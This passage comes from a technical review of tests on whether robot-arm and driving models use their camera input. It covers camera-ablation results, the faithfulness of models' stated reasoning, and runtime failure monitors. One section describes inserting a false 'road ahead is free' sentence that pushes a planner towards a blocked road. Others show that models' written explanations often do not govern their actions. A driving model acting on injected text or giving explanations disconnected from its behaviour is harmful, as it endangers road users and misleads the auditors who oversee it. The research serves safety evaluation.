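Most of these figures come from simulators, where a tester can remove an object from one camera's view or drop a bottle at exactly the same moment in every run. Four of the tests in these studies have a rough counterpart on a real arm.

| Test | Simulation | Real arm |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 goes for the original object after the instruction changes | 86.5% | 80.8% |
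| GR00T N1.7 does the same | 96.5% | 94.2% |
| π0 succeeds after dropping an object | 38% | 7 of 20 runs |
| Success that π0 loses without body readings | 3.7 points | 30 points |
| π0.5 succeeds with a black scene camera | 28.9% | 9 of 10 runs |
| π0.5 succeeds with a black wrist camera | 13.1% | 0 of 10 runs |

Simulation predicts the kinds of failure seen in real arms better than their severity. Like simulated arms, real ones neglect instructions, fail after drops and depend on the wrist camera. But a simulation would have badly underestimated how much π0 relied on its body readings and how well π0.5 could work without its scene camera. The tasks, robots and training data also differed, so simulation alone does not explain the gap.

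The real-world camera-fault trials used a WidowX, a small research arm, which had to put a block in a bowl. The π0.5 model succeeded in all ten runs with working cameras, in five when the scene camera's image was frozen, and in none when the wrist camera's image was frozen. With only ten runs, zero successes is still compatible with a true success rate of up to 28 percent. Nine runs succeeded when the scene camera's image was black, but in two of them the arm touched something it should not have. This never happened with working cameras.

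Body readings made the real arm's movements safer even when the arm still failed its task. With the wrist camera blacked out, π0.5 failed every run, with or without the readings. But in a typical run, the arm's joints stayed at least 10 degrees from their limits with the readings, and came within half a degree without them. In the simulator, freezing drove joints towards their limits more than blackout did, but this result was not consistent on the real arm.

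Zhan and colleagues replaced images only in simulation, and Li and colleagues' early-closing test had no matching runs in which the gripper actually held the cup. The 46 trials show that the arm usually carried on after a miss, but without that comparison they don't show how much seeing the cup outside the gripper changed its movement.

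## What have such tests found in driving models?

Robot arms failed almost every task when testers took away their camera images, but driving planners barely got worse without theirs on the test that most researchers used in 2023. The test uses nuScenes, the collection of recorded drives mentioned earlier. A planner receives the data from one moment of a drive and predicts the car's path for the next three seconds. It scores well if that path stays close to the one the human driver took.

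### Planners without cameras

Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, built a planner that used no cameras. The planner, a small network, received 21 numbers giving the car's position and heading at four recent moments, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, go straight or turn right. Its predicted positions were off by 0.29 m on average, compared with 1.03 m for UniAD and 0.37 m for VAD, two well-known camera-based planners. Its paths hit something in 0.19 percent of cases, compared with 0.31 percent for UniAD and 0.14 percent for VAD. The difference in collisions between it and VAD was two or three cases out of 4,819.

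The researchers called their network an impractical toy. It was helped by a command that they derived from what the driver did next in the recording. If the driver moved more than 2 m to the left in the next three seconds, the command was "turn left". The camera-based planners also received a command. Without the command, the network's error was 0.35 m, still slightly lower than VAD's.

In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Li, Yu and colleagues from NVIDIA and Nanjing University also removed the record of recent positions, because a human driver had produced it. They then added a new measure, the share of planned paths that cross the edge of the road.

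| Planner | Average error | Paths that hit something | Paths that cross the road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Own motion only | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD, cameras only | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| UniAD, cameras and own motion | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD, cameras only | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| VAD, cameras and own motion | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |

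When a planner already had data on the car's own motion, adding camera input improved little except how well the planned path stayed on the road. Driving straight ahead makes up 73.9 percent of nuScenes, and in those scenes the car's current motion is usually enough to predict its path.

Li and colleagues then altered VAD's inputs. Blank camera images reduced its object detection and mapping scores to zero but raised its average path error only from 0.37 to 0.46 m, so its planned paths can't have depended much on the images. Halving the speed reading raised the error to 3.19 m.

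A planner can match the human driver's path more closely yet collide and leave the road more often. In *MAP*, Yin, Kan and Watzenig (2025) added the car's own motion to a planner called UniV2X. Its average error fell from 3.46 to 3.28 m, but its collision rate rose from 0.34 to 0.84 percent and its off-road rate from 0.74 to 1.28 percent.

### Harder tests and a planner that drives from memory

Researchers responded with tests that score the consequences of a plan. NAVSIM leaves out scenes that a car could handle by holding its speed, and it scores a four-second simulated drive on avoiding collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. A planner that uses only the car's own motion scores 66 out of 100, while the best camera-based planners score over 90. Bench2Drive goes further and runs 220 routes in closed loop in the CARLA simulator.

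But Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) found in *Driving on Memory* that a planner can do well on NAVSIM without any view of the current traffic. They replaced the current images given to a planner called DrivoR with stored information from earlier drives past the same spot. This information includes the road layout and where traffic is usually heavy, but not which cars are there now or whether the light is red.

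| Test (higher is better) | Current cameras | Memory instead | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM | 93.7 | 91.1 | 72.9 |
| NAVSIM, version 2 | 46.7 | 45.0 | 28.3 |
| HUGSIM, closed loop | 36.4 | 32.2 | 29.1 |
| Bench2Drive, closed loop | 61.0 | 34.7 | 11.6 |
| RealEngine, with added road users | 53.8 | 28.1 | 39.2 |

Each NAVSIM scene starts with the car's recorded speed and acceleration. If the human driver has already begun to brake for a red light, the planner only has to keep braking, and its memory of a crosswalk ahead is enough to confirm that it should. Every Bench2Drive route starts with the car standing still, so the planner can't infer what to do from the car's initial motion.

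Even in closed loop, a test has to put something in the car's way that the planner could not have predicted from the place or the car's motion. HUGSIM also runs in closed loop, but its scenarios come from 12 mostly straight routes, where the planner did almost as well driving from memory.

*Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (He, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of test on one VLA model, Impromptu-VLA. Removing the model's images raised its error on nuScenes by 7.1 percent and lowered its safety score by 14.6 percent in NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop simulator of dangerous situations.

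The closed-loop test was more sensitive, but it does not clearly show that the model used its camera well. The model collided in 76.6 percent of runs with images and 79.3 percent without. Very coarse images led to more collisions than no images, and shuffling large blocks of the images improved the safety score by 8 percent. He and colleagues suggest that the shuffled images made the model more cautious.

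### A stopped obstacle in the lane

In October 2026, Cercola and colleagues published the most detailed matched-pair test of a driving model so far. They studied Alpamayo-1.5, which takes in the car's recent motion and video from four cameras, writes out its reasoning and then generates a path for the next 6.4 seconds. In CARLA, they built the matched pairs described earlier, with an object 8 to 30 m ahead in the car's lane. For each scene, they had the model generate six paths and counted how many reached the ground the object stood on.

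Across 144 scenes at six sites, 58.1 percent of the paths did. At six other sites, the figure was 65.0 percent.

The model's visual representation contained information about the obstacle. A simple decoder used it to separate scenes with an obstacle from empty ones with an AUC of 0.998, which means it would score a random obstacle scene higher than a random empty one 99.8 percent of the time. Yet the model's plans hit the obstacle in every scene where it stood 8 to 12 m away. The model did respond to the obstacle, and at 8 m most of its plans braked almost to a stop, but too late.

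To find out what the plans depended on instead, the researchers removed one input at a time from 120 recorded clips. Removing the car's motion history changed the planned distance along the road roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. The ratio was about 12 on another 120 clips that NVIDIA had marked as unusual, such as work zones and dense pedestrian traffic. Relative to motion history, the cameras had much more influence on steering than on planned distance.

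The researchers also ran Alpamayo-1.5 in AlpaSim, a closed-loop simulator that reconstructs real drives. When they placed a stationary vehicle 40 m ahead of the car, the share of runs with a frontal collision rose from about one in four to about four in five. The car could still have stopped comfortably, with a deceleration of at most 1.4 m/s².

In the stricter test described earlier, a car already in the recording stopped, and in 24 scenes Alpamayo-1.5 had to brake to avoid hitting it. The model slowed by about 2 m/s compared with the run in which the other car drove on, but still hit it in 13 of the 24 scenes.

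### Adding a stopping constraint

To find out whether the model could produce a proper stop, Cercola and colleagues built a stopping requirement into the way it generates a path. Alpamayo-1.5 starts from random numbers and turns them into a path in a series of small steps. At each step k, the network supplies a direction v in which to move the unfinished path x. The researchers added one term:

x(k+1) = x(k) + Δt × v − η × ∇E

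E is a penalty that grows as the path runs farther past a safe stopping point, ∇E is the direction in which the penalty rises fastest, and η sets the strength of the correction. Each step therefore also pulls the path back towards the stopping point. For example, suppose the car measures distances from a point 4 m behind its front, and an obstacle's centre is 20 m ahead of that point. If the obstacle extends 2 m towards the car and the buffer is 1 m, the stopping point is 20 − 2 − 4 − 1 = 13 m ahead.

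With this constraint, the share of paths entering the footprint fell from 58.1 to 14.5 percent at the first six sites and from 65.0 to 6.0 percent at the others. All the remaining cases at the first six sites involved obstacles 8 m away, which left too little room to stop. In the 24 closed-loop scenes that required braking, contacts fell from 13 to zero.

So the model could produce a safe stop, and weak action authority is the best remaining explanation for its failures. But the researchers gave the constraint each obstacle's exact position and kept the constraint on throughout. In half of the guided runs, the vehicle stayed at least 18 m from the stopped car, which is safe but much farther than most drivers would stay in traffic.

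A usable version would have to find the obstacle and decide when to brake. The researchers trained small decoders to read both from the model's own visual representation. At sites not used to train the decoders, this cut the share of paths entering the obstacle's footprint from 65.0 to 11.7 percent, with no measured loss of progress on clear roads.

The automatic version did not carry over to AlpaSim. Decoders trained on CARLA's images could no longer tell runs with a hazard from runs without one. After retraining on AlpaSim's images, they detected vehicles better but still had trouble telling a stopped car from one driving ahead normally, so a car that relied on them might brake for ordinary traffic.

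### How far the evidence reaches

The ratio of 12 is weaker evidence against the model than the matched pairs are. On a clear road, the distance even an ideal planner covers depends mostly on speed. In 6.4 seconds, it covers 64 m at 10 m/s and 32 m at 5 m/s. Removing its speed input would therefore change its plan a great deal, while removing its camera input might change little. Either removal also gives the model an input it may never have received in training.

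The same problem affects another result in the study. In 273 recorded scenes with a stationary object ahead, the planned distance had a correlation of 0.65 with the car's speed and 0.01 with the distance to the object. But most of the objects were vehicles parked at the kerb, and only 2.5 percent of the planned paths entered an object's footprint. None of the objects required the car to brake, and a careful human driver would also have passed most of them without slowing.

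The evidence for weak authority therefore comes from the scenes in which the car had to brake, and every hazard in them was synthetic. Some were objects rendered in CARLA, and others were reconstructed vehicles that the researchers had moved or stopped. The failure appeared in two quite different simulators, so a rendering fault is a less likely explanation. But the collision rates come from staged situations, so they can't be used to estimate how often the model would crash on a road.

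### Senna and VaVAM

Cercola and colleagues also tested two models with different designs. One of them, Senna, outputs a driving decision in words instead of a path. It chose to slow down or stop in 12 percent of cases both with and without an obstacle, although it often described the stopped vehicle. Changing the speed in its input did affect how often it braked.

VaVAM plans from video and receives no speed reading. On recorded scenes, its planned paths entered an obstacle's footprint less often than Alpamayo-1.5's. But in closed loop on the same scenes, it collided as often as Alpamayo-1.5 and left the road in most runs. Its plans tended to move sideways, and a path that avoids the obstacle passes the footprint test even if it takes the car off the road.

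The repeated-frame test described earlier shows this measure's weakness more clearly, because it reduced VaVAM's intrusion score to zero without the model avoiding anything. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) reports a related problem with AlpaSim's closed-loop scores, which mean little without a check on progress because a car may stay still or advance only briefly, and a car that never moves will not run into a parked one.

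The two comparisons make it unlikely that only Alpamayo-1.5 responds badly to obstacles. The three models may still fail for different reasons. They differ in their training data, sensors and outputs, and the researchers ran the full diagnosis only on Alpamayo-1.5.

### Six models tested on real scenes

A month later, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) ran an independent test with more realistic images in *ReactBench-AD*. They inserted a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian or a stationary car into real camera recordings, at a point that the car carrying the cameras reached within two seconds. They placed the object consistently in every camera view and earlier frame, and changed only the pixels of the object and its shadow. A standard object detector found the inserted objects in 99.3 percent of the front-camera images, so they were easy to see.

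The researchers generated one plan with the object visible and another from the original scene, then checked both against the object. A safe plan here avoids an at-fault collision and stays on the road. The model's gain from seeing the object is the difference in the share of safe plans. These are the gains in percentage points on 3,228 NAVSIM scenes when the object was two seconds ahead.

| Model | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
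|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 8.7 | 17.6 | 28.8 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 8.4 | 12.3 | 22.4 |
| AutoVLA | 0.9 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| ReCogDrive | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| DriveWAM | 0.1 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| SimWAM | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.3 |

AutoVLA had the largest share of plans that barely changed when a crossing pedestrian appeared, with 34.9 percent moving by less than 5 cm on average. DriveWAM and SimWAM are world-action models, which learn to predict video, but that training did not by itself produce strong reactions.

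The two Alpamayo models reacted most, even though NAVSIM's camera setup differs from the one they trained with. On 1,045 scenes closer to their training data, Alpamayo 1.5 gained 35.7 points for a standing pedestrian, but 62 percent of its plans were still unsafe. Alpamayo 2, the newer model, gained only 15.9 points. Excluding scenes where even hard braking could not prevent a collision barely changed the gains.

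These results are consistent with the finding that Alpamayo-1.5 responds too weakly to obstacles, and they make simulated scenery a less likely explanation. However, the inserted objects did not look fully real, and the test scored only one plan per scene, so a model that reacted half a second later would get no credit. Theodoridis and colleagues also describe two other recent studies that edited real images. One removed pedestrians and found that planners rarely showed genuine avoidance, and the other inserted hazards and found that planners often drove into them.

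*GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) also provides closed-loop evidence, from a team's entry to an AlpaSim challenge. In early runs, the entry lost most of its points through collisions that were its own fault, mainly when its plan did not brake for slow or stopped vehicles ahead. The team tried history dropout, which hides the car's past motion during some of the training so that the model cannot always copy it, but found no clear improvement.

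Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, changed the situation in words, such as by asking what would happen if a green light turned red. Across 13 models, most plans either changed too much or stayed close to the original path. Because the changes were made in text, the test gives little evidence about whether models act on camera input. The results again show that accuracy on recorded drives is a poor guide to how a model handles a changed situation. UniDrive-VLA had the smallest error on the original scenes, 0.68 m, but its error rose to 2.90 m when the question changed what lay ahead.

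### Higher scores and weaker reactions

Scores on recorded data don't reveal this fault because human drivers rarely let an obstacle become an emergency. Training on such data can also weaken the reactions. Theodoridis and colleagues compared versions of ReCogDrive saved after successive stages of training, in scenes where the car was moving at less than 20 km/h and the stationary car was two seconds ahead.

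| Last completed stage | NAVSIM score | Gain in safe plans from seeing the car |
|---|---|---|
| Training the vision-language model on driving | 84.1 | 10.4 points |
| Imitation learning | 86.5 | 4.9 points |
| Reinforcement learning | 90.8 | 3.3 points |

Reinforcement learning here means generating several plans and training the model to favor those with higher NAVSIM scores. SimWAM showed the same pattern: its gain fell from 6.1 to 4.1 points as its score rose from 90.3 to 91.9. ReCogDrive's biggest drop is hard to attribute to imitation learning alone, because the way the model outputs a path also changed at that stage.

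More reinforcement learning on hazardous scenes would probably help little, because it can only strengthen plans that the model already produces. The researchers generated 32 plans for each of 300 hazardous scenes, and training would have strengthened a safe plan in only 1.3 percent of the scenes. ReCogDrive may therefore have a different problem from Alpamayo-1.5, which could brake once it had a stopping constraint. Nobody has reported trying that constraint on ReCogDrive.

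Instead, the researchers wrote the correct response themselves. They kept the human driver's path but changed the speed along it so that the car would brake steadily and stop 1 m before the object. The required deceleration is v² / (2s), where v is the current speed and s is the distance left. At 5 m/s with 10 m left, that is 25 / 20, or 1.25 m/s². They capped the deceleration at 8 m/s², about the hardest a car can brake on a dry road.

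The researchers trained only the part of ReCogDrive that outputs the path, for 276 steps. A third of the examples were edited to show an object in the vehicle's path, a third were edited to show the same kinds of object beside the path, and a third were unedited. The examples with objects beside the path were meant to keep the model from learning to brake whenever it detected signs of editing.

The gain in safe plans, averaged over all objects and distances, rose from 0.5 to 41.4 points, while the NAVSIM score fell only from 86.2 to 86.0. The model also reacted to animals, which were not in the new training data, with a gain of 28.1 points. The vision-language part had not changed, so it must already have supplied information about the blocked path that the original model mostly did not use.

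In the most useful check, the researchers took 308 real, unedited scenes with a nearly stationary vehicle 5 to 15 m ahead and changed only the speed they gave the model, so that the car appeared to be on course to hit the vehicle. The share of safe plans rose from 6.8 percent before the extra training to 54.2 percent after it. Some of the remaining unsafe plans were unavoidable, because the set included cases with only half a second to impact. The test was open loop, so it does not show how the retrained model would behave over a whole drive.

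## Does a model's stated reason show what it sensed?

Some driving models write a reason before they act. Alpamayo-1.5, for example, may write that it will stop for a pedestrian in the crosswalk and then generate its path. An auditor can treat that sentence as a record of what the model sensed and why it acted only if the text depends on the camera images and the path depends on the text.

Training doesn't ensure that a driving model's stated reason reflects what it sensed, or that the model acts on that reason. Recordings of human driving don't include the driver's reasons, so developers add them afterwards. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 the images, a list of objects in the scene and the path the driver went on to take, and had it explain that path. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* describes combining automatic labelling with human work. The driving model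 is then scored on how well it matches both the explanation and the path. It can do well by writing the text from the images and continuing the car's recent motion, without using the text to choose the path.

### Does the text depend on the images?

*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tests this with DriveBench, a benchmark of 20,498 questions on driving scenes, such as how a nearby car is moving or what the driver should do next. Twelve vision-language models answered the questions when they were shown clean images, images with one of 15 kinds of damage such as fog or a failed camera, and black images, which left only the text of the question.

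On multiple-choice questions about how objects were moving, GPT-4o answered 59.0 percent correctly with clean images and 59.5 percent with black ones. Random guessing would score about 33 percent. LLaVA-1.5, an open model, scored 50 percent with both. The largest Qwen2-VL model fell from 60 percent with clean images to 23.5 percent with black ones, so its answers depended on the images.

A model can score high without the pictures if the same answer is right for most questions. DriveBench draws on an older collection, DriveLM, where "going straight" is the right answer to 78.6 percent of the multiple-choice questions about the car's own next move. Fine-tuning on these questions rewards a model for always giving that answer. Xie and colleagues evened out the answers in their own benchmark, but the questions still name the camera and the object's position in the image, and a model can guess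 from these how the object is probably moving.

Written answers, which another language model graded, were even harder to judge. GPT-4o kept about 95 percent of its score when shown only black images. Many models scored lower when the question mentioned the image damage, partly because they more often replied that they couldn't tell. When the question didn't mention it, they usually answered confidently, so a fluent description is no evidence that the camera was working.

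Yu, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts*, report 96 percent accuracy on severely damaged images, but they also gave their model a written list of the objects in the scene, with distances and movements, taken from the dataset's labels. A model could answer well from this list without using the images, and a car on the road has no such list.

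Newer tests on models that plan paths show that the models' text does respond to the images. When Manalu and colleagues erased the object a model had cited as its reason, the model's new text no longer cited it. This held for all three models they tested this way, including Alpamayo-1.5, for which they erased 157 objects.

But text that responds to the images can still be wrong. Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (*Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, 2026) ran Alpamayo-R1, the predecessor of Alpamayo 1.5, 300 times on 100 scenes. Its text matched the scene in 42.5 percent of cases and left out 94 pedestrians. Theodoridis and colleagues found that Alpamayo 1.5 described an inserted stationary car as stationary in 33 percent of cases, and Alpamayo 2 did so in 24 percent. Omissions are hard to interpret because these models write only a sentence and may leave out something they have encoded.

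The text is also a mediocre indicator of hazards. In a test by Cercola and colleagues, Alpamayo-1.5's text called for caution in 55 percent of the frames that needed it and in 15 percent of ordinary frames. A small decoder applied to the model's visual representation did better, flagging 71 percent of the frames that needed caution and 11 percent of ordinary frames.

### Does the path depend on the text?

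Song and colleagues trained several versions of a driving model, each with different inputs, and scored them in simulated drives.

| What the model had | Driving score at 3 seconds |
|---|---|
| Images, written reasoning, own motion and route | 92.4 |
| The same without written reasoning | 92.6 |
| Own motion and route only | 92.5 |
| Images and written reasoning only | 79.2 |

Neither the written reasoning nor the cameras improved the score, so these drives may have been too easy to need either. Song and colleagues avoided that problem in a second test by replacing the decision in the first model's text with an incompatible one from another scene. Following the new decision should have lowered the score, but the score only fell from 92.4 to 92.2. The path may still have changed in ways that the score doesn't measure.

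They then mirrored the car's recorded sideways movement, so that a drift to the left appeared as a drift to the right. In every case they inspected, the text still gave a correct justification for the original manoeuvre, based on the images, but the path followed the altered motion record and turned the other way.

Cercola and colleagues ran two tests on Alpamayo-1.5. In 120 recorded clips, they swapped the model's text and left its other inputs unchanged. The planned distance changed less than when they altered any other input. In a simulator, they placed a stopped car 8 m ahead and turned it from facing along the lane to sitting sideways across it. The share of texts calling for a stop rose from 10.4 to 99.0 percent, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 m.

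The broadside test has more striking numbers but is weaker evidence, because turning the car changes the images as well as the text. The images can affect the path directly, so the 0.41 m could be the sum of two larger effects in opposite directions. If the car's centre stays 8 m away, turning it broadside also moves its nearest point over a metre farther away, so a good plan could stop slightly later. That may be why the planned distance went up instead of down. Most plans at this range already braked almost to a stop, so the text could not have shortened them much. Cercola and colleagues treat the result only as supporting evidence.

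Swapping only the text avoids these problems, but text from another ordinary drive may call for the same action, such as keeping to the lane. Manalu and colleagues therefore edited the text to change the stated decision. They kept the images and the car's motion the same and measured how far the path moved on average. For the first four rows, they subtracted the shift caused by a harmless paraphrase.

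| Change | AutoVLA | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision rewritten | 0.26 m | 0.48 m | 0.64 m |
| Decision negated | 0.04 m | 0.10 m | 0.60 m |
| Decision taken from another scene | 0.11 m | 0.07 m | 0.48 m |
| Text deleted | 0.67 m | 0.22 m | under 0.01 m |
| Cameras blanked | 2.58 m | 3.24 m | 3.28 m |

Alpamayo-1.5's path depends on what its text means, though the largest shift from changing the text was only a fifth of the shift from blanking the cameras. AutoVLA's path shifted most when the text was removed and much less when the text's meaning changed.

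The two Alpamayo models share a design, but Alpamayo-1.5 had an extra stage of reinforcement learning, which may have strengthened the link between text and path. Song and colleagues tried reinforcement learning on their models and found no such benefit.

### When the text and the path agree

An auditor might simply check whether the text matches the path. Mayumu and colleagues found an average consistency of 48.3 percent for Alpamayo-R1. Manalu and colleagues looked at 155 scenes where Alpamayo-1.5's text named left or right, and the path ended on the stated side in 71 of them, about the rate expected by chance. The measure is crude, because a car that nudges left on a road that bends right still ends up to the right of its initial heading.

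AutoVLA's path ended on the side given in its text in 66 of 74 scenes from the same dataset, although changing the text's meaning had barely moved the path. The text and the path probably both depend on the same inputs, such as the route instruction, so they can agree without one causing the other.

An auditor who reads only the models' text can also miss a difference in their behaviour. Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2 recognised an inserted standing pedestrian in their text at similar rates, 60 and 56 percent. But Theodoridis and colleagues found that the pedestrian's presence improved the safety of Alpamayo 1.5's plans more than twice as much as it improved the safety of Alpamayo 2's.

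In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish reasoning that improves driving from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model arrived at its action. They compared the driving model Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning on 200 scenes. Its paths often became more accurate even where its stated reasoning hadn't changed or didn't match the scene.

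They then trained a second model, Pinocchio, to check whether a driving model's scene description fits the images, its justification fits the description, its decision fits the justification, and its path fits both the decision and the justification. They used Pinocchio's verdicts as a reward in training. On German roads, 61.4 percent of outputs then passed every check, compared with 43.4 percent for a model rewarded only for accurate paths. The average path error was slightly higher, at 4.32 m instead of 4.17 m.

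Foutter and colleagues show mathematically that a faithful model would pass all these checks if the checks were perfect. But passing them doesn't prove that a model is faithful, because it can write a perfectly consistent explanation and compute its path without using it. The only way to rule that out is to change the explanation and see whether the path changes.

They also painted hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. Their model responded properly in both its text and its path in 7.6 percent of cases, compared with 4.6 percent for Alpamayo-1.5. That is about five scenes compared with three, too few to show that the training helped. Google's Gemini models painted the hazards, judged the responses and labelled Pinocchio's training data, so any blind spot they share could affect all three.

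### Making the action follow the text

Engineers can enforce a match between a robot's stated plan and its actions. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, did this for a robot arm that writes its next step before moving. Its written plans were usually right, but it might write that it would pick up the soup and then grasp the cream cheese. Their method generates several possible movements, simulates the result of each, and has a separate vision-language model pick the one that best matches the written step, which the arm then carries out. This raised success by 8 percent on familiar tasks and by up to 15 percent over earlier methods on new combinations of tasks.

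The method needs at least one good movement to choose from and a good prediction of what each movement will do, which is easy to get in a simulator and harder on a real arm. It also assumes the written step is correct. If the cup has fallen but the written step is still to put it on the shelf, the check will pick the movement that best matches that mistaken step. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes checking a driving model's path against its text during operation, which would also miss mistakes in the text.

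In *Seeing Is Not Steering*, Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026) kept the reasoning outside the planner. One model lists facts about the scene, such as a red light, the gap to the vehicle ahead and the length of free road. A separate planner, which they left unchanged, proposes 32 paths. Fixed rules then remove any path that contradicts a listed fact. For example, if the list gives 12 m of free road, the rules allow a 3 m margin and remove every path that would take the front bumper more than 15 m. The vehicle follows the best remaining path, or the planner's original choice if none remains.

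This design shows how the text affects the path, because every change to the path comes with the fact that caused it, but that fact can be wrong. On recorded scenes, the model missed about a third of red lights, and the rules can't change the path in response to a fact the model missed. When the rules did change the path, the stated fact matched the simulator only 40 percent of the time.

The rules raised the planner's score on a hard version of NAVSIM from 41.2 to 43.6. Jain and colleagues tested whether the facts caused this gain by switching the planner to its next-best path in the same frames without using any facts. The rules scored 2.0 points higher than this control, a margin that could be due to chance. With exact facts from maps and labels, the margin over a matching control was 3.6 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Correct facts can therefore help, but the benefit of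 the model's own facts remains unproven.

Giving the facts to a learned component as an extra input worked no better. One component that ranked the planner's paths changed its choice in more than a third of frames when the facts were removed. But its chosen path agreed with the facts only about half the time, and it scored slightly lower with the facts than without them. The component was weak to begin with, so a better design might use the facts well.

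### When the text overrides the camera

When a model's written explanation strongly affects its planned path, false text can outweigh a correct image. Winter, Engel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *GridDriver* on a model that can write an explanation before it plans. They inserted sentences into the explanation, kept the recorded scene the same, and compared the new three-second plans with plans made after neutral text or no text.

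| Inserted text | Scene | Change in planned distance |
|---|---|---|
| Warning about a pedestrian | Pedestrian present | −0.46 m |
| Warning about a pedestrian | No pedestrian | −0.49 m |
| "Road ahead is free" | Road free | +0.64 m |
| "Road ahead is free" | Road blocked | +0.55 m |

The pedestrian warning had nearly the same effect whether or not a pedestrian was present. A false warning delays the car slightly, but a false all-clear makes a waiting car drive towards whatever is blocking it.

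Half a metre is a small change over three seconds, and the researchers scored single plans without having the car carry them out. Part of the effect may also have little to do with what the explanation means, since even a generic sentence lengthened the plans of stopped cars by 0.96 m. This may be because explanations in the training data often come just as a car starts to move.

The model can also produce false text itself. A reviewer compared 200 of its explanations with the camera images and found that 20 percent were not fully correct. An audit of such a model should therefore include a test that pairs a blocked road with a false statement that the road is clear. To pass, the car should stay where it is.

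## Which checks work while the robot is running?

A matched-pair test needs two runs that differ in one fact, but a robot at work gets only one. If the cup slips, nobody can observe what the arm would have done with the cup still in its gripper. A runtime monitor, which separately checks the sensors, the policy or its actions during operation, has to work from that single run. Some checks from conventional control engineering work for a learned policy with almost no change, while others need a prediction that the policy doesn't make.

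### Checking images before the policy receives them

Checks for impossible values, stuck readings and late messages work just as well when the data goes into a neural network, because they don't depend on what uses the data. A simple program can detect a black camera image from its brightness and a frozen one by comparing it with the previous image. It can also check for glare, which leaves many pixels at maximum brightness. Carmakers such as Tesla warn drivers when the cameras' view is poor.

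Interpreting a suspicious image is harder. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ActFovea* that when an image hardly changes, it may be old, or the arm may have paused. Their monitor uses the arm's joint angles to calculate where the gripper should appear in the image and how far it should have moved. If the joints have turned but the image hasn't changed, the image is old. This check works like the parity relation between distance and speed, but it compares the camera image with the joint readings.

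The researchers tested the monitor on π0 in 2,000 simulated runs in which both cameras froze. Without the monitor, π0 finished 3 percent of the runs and failed the rest with no protective stop. With it, every run ended in a controlled stop, an average of two small movements after the monitor detected the fault. When they switched off the stopping function, the arm made an average of 259 more movements after detection.

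A cruder rule paused the arm whenever the images looked old or repeated. When the images were only three frames late, this rule kept the arm paused, and success fell from 76 percent to zero. ActFovea instead shifted the late images to match the arm's current position, which raised success to 86 percent. When the cameras worked properly, π0 succeeded about as often with the monitor as without it, so false alarms rarely caused it to fail. But the researchers designed the monitor around the same kinds of fault that they tested, so it may do worse on others.

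### Predicting the next image

Developers can get a residual like the Kalman filter's by adding a world model, a network that uses the robot's recent images and commands to predict what the robot will sense next.

*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes one such check for a surgical robot. A network learned from successful demonstrations which images can follow four recent images and the next four commands. While the robot works, the monitor waits until those four commands finish, which takes about 0.4 seconds on the real robot, and then scores how unusual the new image is.

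The network generates a plausible image by changing random noise in gradual steps. To score a real image, the monitor runs those steps backwards and turns the image into noise, ε. An expected image gives ordinary noise, while a surprising one gives noise far from the average. The score is

r = ‖ε / σ‖²

where σ is the normal spread of the noise. It plays the same part as the squared residual divided by its expected variance in the Kalman test.

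The researchers tested 20 kinds of failure in four tasks, two simulated and two on a real robot. The failures included dropped objects, frozen cameras and simulated blood on the lens. Using the wrist camera, the main version detected 95.6 percent of failures and raised a false alarm in 2.5 percent of successful runs. Across four training runs from different random starting points, detection averaged 93.4 percent and false alarms averaged 4.7 percent. The alarm came on average 0.98 seconds after the failure began. That may be soon enough for a slow arm, but a car at 10 m/s would travel almost 10 m in that time.

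*Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a world model to predict what the robot's next movements will lead to, and a detector that learns from past runs which predictions tend to come before failure. The detector never compares a prediction with the image that follows, so it has no true residual. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures it catches and the share of successes it does not flag, was 94 percent on long LIBERO tasks and 78 percent on household tasks lasting over 8,000 steps. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the threshold setting that worked best in the tests. *ReAP* (2026) combines both approaches, using one model to score the current image and another to score the risk of the proposed movement.

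### Why a healthy but unused sensor passes both checks

Suppose a vehicle drives towards a stopped car without braking. Its camera works, so every image passes the health checks. The world model receives the command to keep going and correctly predicts that the stopped car will look larger in the next image, so the residual stays small until the collision.

The residual check is more likely to catch the dropped cup, because the model predicts that the cup will rise with the gripper, and the residual jumps when it falls instead. A second later, all the recent images show the cup on the table, and the model may correctly predict that it will stay there. The residual can then shrink even though the arm is still heading for the shelf, so the system has to act on the first alarm rather than wait for a long series of them.

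Neither check examines how the policy uses the image. A residual alarm also doesn't make the policy respond, so something outside the policy has to stop the arm or send it back for the cup.

### Detecting failure from the policy's internal state

A fact can be available inside a network without governing its movements, so a separate detector may be able to use information that the policy neglects. *SAFE* (2025) describes a detector of this kind for VLA models:

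1. Run the robot on several tasks and label each whole run as a success or a failure.
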